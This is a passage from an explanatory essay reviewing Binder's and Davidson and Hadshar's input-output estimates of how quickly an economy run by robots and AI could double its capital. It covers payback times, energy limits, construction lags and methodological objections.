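Binder then replaces the workers with robots. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works day and night. Every job, physical or mental, also needs computing, which firms rent from data centres. The 2017 tables have no humanoid robot industry, so Binder builds one from existing industries. The new industry buys the same inputs as a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical equipment makers, and its factories resemble car factories. Binder also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities,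 which brings the total capital to roughly $34 trillion.

With plants working their present hours, this economy grows at 0.56 a year and doubles in about 15 months. If plants run around the clock and stop only for things like maintenance and tool changes, it grows at 0.79 a year and doubles in about 11 months. Construction's share of output rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and machinery's from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Robot makers and data centres together account for less than 2 per cent.

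That small share is the basis for Binder's claim that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, but the effect is larger in the series' figures. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each job needs ten times as much computing, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and doubling takes 18 months instead of 11. That is still fast, but cheap gears and chips matter more than Binder's summary suggests.

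Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 of them, including the United States, using coarser data and assuming labour was free, and set aside Ireland and Britain because their figures looked unreliable. Doubling times for the rest ranged from about a year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. French and German factories probably don't differ that much, so part of the gap may come from how each country's statisticians value capital.

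### What a sector payback time counts

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives payback times for single industries. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including indirect inputs. The calculation again assumes plants run around the clock, and it leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need. The next table converts Binder's figures from years to weeks. Its second column describes an economy that replaces fossil fuels with electricity from present-day solar farms.

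| | Present energy sources (weeks) | All-electric, solar (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Electric power | 4.3 | 82 |
| Machine tools | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Machine shops | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Iron and steel | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Compute | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Whole economy, time to produce its own capital** | **45** | **109** |
| **Whole economy, doubling time** | **31** | **75** |

In the original units, machine tools take 0.079 years, electric power 0.082, machine shops 0.052, steel 0.050 and compute 0.028. The whole economy grows at a rate of 1.15 per year with present energy sources and 0.48 per year with solar power.

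The definition makes it sound as though the steel industry could rebuild itself in under three weeks, but the number counts something narrower. In an appendix, Binder combines the three sets of numbers into a single table:

M = (I − A − D)⁻¹ B

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Each entry in M is the total output of one industry needed to build and maintain enough plant for another industry to produce a dollar of output a year. An industry's payback time is the entry where its row meets its column. For steel, that is all the steel that goes into a new steelworks, including the steel used up in making the works' other parts, and it equals 2.6 weeks of the new works' output. The payback time doesn't include the concrete, motors and electricity that the works also needs.

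An economy can take a year to reproduce its capital even if each industry needs only weeks to make its own part of a new plant. In a simple example, ten industries each need plant worth one year of their own output, and every plant consists of equal parts of all ten products. Ignoring materials and wear, each industry takes a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to make its own contribution to a second plant. The economy takes a full year to produce its own capital because each plant also needs the other nine products. If every industry is split into two, each making half of the old product's components, the payback times fall to about two and a half weeks, but the economy grows no faster. Binder's payback times are short partly because the government's tables divide the economy so finely.

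For the same reason, a payback time gives only an upper limit on growth. An economy cannot grow faster than one divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on. For steel, this limit is about 20 per year, or a doubling in less than two weeks. The steel industry could reach it only if all its inputs other than steel were free.

Compute is the clearest example of how much the measure can leave out. Binder estimates that a server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and earns about $140,000 a year in rent, so it takes about three years to earn back its cost. Its payback time by this measure is only a week and a half, because building a data centre takes little computing.

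The machine-tool figure is easier to compare with a real plant. In 1997 Haas took about two weeks to make as many machine tools as it used. Binder's four weeks covers the whole American industry and includes indirect uses, so the two figures agree fairly well. Hanson's "few weeks" reasonably describes how quickly machine tools can make machine tools, but they are only a small part of what an economy needs to double.

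### The slowest input

Energy production has the longest payback times in the table. The payback time for electric power rises from 4 weeks to 82 when solar farms supply it, probably because a solar farm needs more equipment than a gas-fired station to produce the same electricity, and because electricity in an all-electric economy also replaces the coal and gas that steelworks and cement kilns burn. Engineers also estimate long payback times for individual energy systems, most of which take around a year to return the energy spent on building them.

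But even if energy were free, Binder's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which would shorten the doubling time from 31 weeks to 24. Steel, machine tools and other capital goods would then limit growth.

Growth at the rates in the faster column cannot last long. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate. After about two doublings, the slower solar rate is therefore the better guide, unless someone finds a faster way to build power supplies.

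Binder thinks AI could find one, and outlines a solar system designed to last one year instead of twenty-five. Its panels are thin plastic films that machines unroll over the ground, and batteries made mostly from iron ore store energy for the night. With a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Including the factories that make the system and the delays in building them, Binder estimates that it could double in a little over two weeks. However, the design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at large scale, and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Even if it works, the rest of the economy would need faster methods to keep up.

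### Lags, short-lived machines and old methods

Construction lags reduce these rates less than they reduced the fastest figures for Tesla's Shanghai plant. The first part of Binder's series sets separate lags for structures and equipment. Lags of six months for structures and five weeks for equipment lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.66. If the lag for structures is two years, the rate falls to 0.48, which still means doubling in about 17 months. These lags are average waits for materials, so a two-year lag corresponds to roughly four years of construction.

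The third part of the series gives each industry its own lag, based on the fastest builds so far. Binder assumes that permits take no time and excludes order backlogs. Some delays remain because concrete has to harden and a new chip fab has to improve its yield.

The table shows how the result changes as Binder varies the production methods. Every row assumes round-the-clock operation and includes the cost of robots and computing. All rows except the first also include the shortened lags.

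| Version | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, no lags | 0.79 | 11 |
| 2017 methods with lags | 0.68 | 12 |
| Without offices and other things only people need | 0.88 | 9 |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived capital and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 |
| Without things only people need, plus older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 |
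| Older methods for all 97 comparable goods, better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 |

Shorter-lived capital helps because fast growth makes later output worth much less. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a firm does well to buy a machine that lasts thirty years. But an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in that time, so the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life. Building something cheaper and replacing it sooner works better, as Feynman proposed for the Autofac. This change alone raises the rate from 0.68 to a little under 0.85, and cheaper buildings account for about half the gain. However, Binder took the limits for each type of equipment from an AI model's engineering judgement, and says that no measurements support them.

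Older methods also help, because they use less machinery. Over seventy years American industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed for each dollar of output. If labour is treated as free, the economy's von Neumann growth rate fell by more than half over that period. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery may be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and much more equipment.

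To test this, Binder combined tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and had a computer choose the best source for each of 97 goods that have changed little enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. An aluminium smelter from the 1972 table has to use construction and even law firms from 1972, but all robots and computers come from 2017. The comparison is most reliable for goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours and least reliable for machinery, whose dollar values Binder has to adjust for inflation.

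Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower rate is easier to defend because it requires little more than removing offices and using some well-documented older methods, while the higher rate adds several uncertain gains together. Binder did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion on the new methods. All these rates assume that the economy reinvests all its output. According to Binder, an economy that used 2017 methods and reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months.

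### A simpler ratio

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar answer by dividing the $5.4 trillion of physical capital that US manufacturers used in 2022 by the $2.6 trillion of value they added. (The text gives these figures in billions, but the sector is a thousand times larger than that.) The capital takes 2.1 years to produce its own value, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as a doubling time of about two years. If new plant immediately helped to make more, the doubling time would be closer to 17 months.

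Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. They think building factories quickly may cost more, but that the effect is small. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making capital goods, and they expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the expense of having robots do that work. They also think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate that it would be roughly a year or less.

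The last adjustment accounts for most of the change and has the least evidence behind it. It is based on differences in productivity between workers and between firms. Binder looked at similar differences between plants and concluded that AI could close only about a third of the gap, which would speed up growth modestly.

The ratio also covers only manufacturing, but factories buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, whose capital is missing from the $5.4 trillion. Binder's method includes that capital. Assuming free labour and present working hours, it gives 1.6 years for the economy to produce its own capital. The two results are close but not independent, because both use capital figures from the same government agency, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting their approach.

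### Getting to the fastest mix

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In a LessWrong comment, Binder (posting as djbinder) separated two questions: how fast today's economy could grow with the equipment it has, and how fast an economy could grow with today's technology if all its equipment suited rapid growth. The first part of the series answers the second question.

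The American economy is far from that mix. Machinery would have to grow to about 16 times its present share of output. In Binder's model of the change, machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital.

Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would bring the first doubling of energy only a few months sooner, even if builders could recover all the materials. Most existing capital either makes things people need or, like housing, is of little use in a factory. Saving more stops helping once investment reaches about 70 per cent of output, because the machinery and construction industries are then growing as fast as they physically can.

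The first doubling of the economy would therefore take several times as long as the headline rate implies. The year-long doublings come afterwards and depend on production methods that would by then be several years older.

### What the data can miss

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism, because the calculation assumes machines can already do every job and measures how fast production could grow without considering whether owners and governments would let it grow that fast.

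The calculation itself is also open to objection, because an input-output table has fixed recipes. A car takes the same amount of steel however scarce steel becomes, and a hundred times as many cars take exactly a hundred times as much. Binder replies that this makes the estimate conservative, because firms chose their 2017 methods to suit human workers and human wages, and better choices would speed up growth. This is a good reply about methods, but fixed recipes also leave out any rise in the inputs needed per unit as output grows. Binder concedes this for mining. Making all mining and oil and gas extraction ten times as capital-intensive would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.32. Most of the fall comes from oil and gas, which alone would reduce the rate to 0.41. Leontief's success in forecasting steel doesn't settle whether fixed recipes would hold here, because his forecast covered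 five years of ordinary growth rather than a sixteenfold shift towards machinery.

Another objection is that the tables record dollars, while the argument is about physical goods. Binder answers that the entries are detailed enough to follow the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours closely. A stronger answer is that changing the price of a good doesn't change the calculated growth rate. If the price of chips doubles, a fab needs half as much capital per dollar of chips, but everyone who buys chips needs twice as many dollars' worth, and the two changes cancel. TSMC's own-value time, by contrast, would halve. This dependence on prices is the main fault of that measure, and the input-output method avoids it.

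The cancellation works only if each industry sells one uniform product at one price. If an industry sells both garden-gate hinges and precision bearings, a dollar of its output could be either. The more varied an industry's products, the less we can infer about any one of them from its average recipe.

The 398 industries have only about 70 separate figures for capital intensity, because the government reports capital for about 70 broad groups and Binder gives every industry the figure for its group. In the model, a maker of thread grinders therefore needs as much plant per dollar of output as the average machinery firm. Binder also models a closed economy, in which American industry in effect makes the goods the country now imports. An EUV lithography machine from the Netherlands then takes no more capital to produce than the same value of ordinary American chip-making equipment.

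The capital figures may be too low. They measure what machines and buildings are worth after depreciation, which can be far less than the cost of new equipment, as in TSMC's accounts. If the average machine has lost a third of its value but still works as well as it did when new, new plant costs 50% more than the data suggest. The growth rate would then drop by a third, from 0.79 to 0.53, and the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 16.

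A scarce component inside a broad industry is harder to allow for. Binder accepted this in the discussion of chips, but considers it easy to fix by looking at the industry in more detail. Binder also replied there that more production can make up for long lead times, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a part makes up 1 per cent of the value of new plant and takes three years longer to make than everything else. In an economy that doubles every year, its makers must start eight times as many as their customers are installing now, because the economy will be eight times larger when the parts are ready. That ties up resources worth 8 per cent of today's new plant instead of 1 per cent, which would slow growth by less than a tenth.

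The sum assumes the makers are already large enough to start eight times as many. Input-output tables show what firms bought in 2017, but not how long a maker of grinders would need to double its output, or how quickly Zeiss could train more people to polish mirrors.
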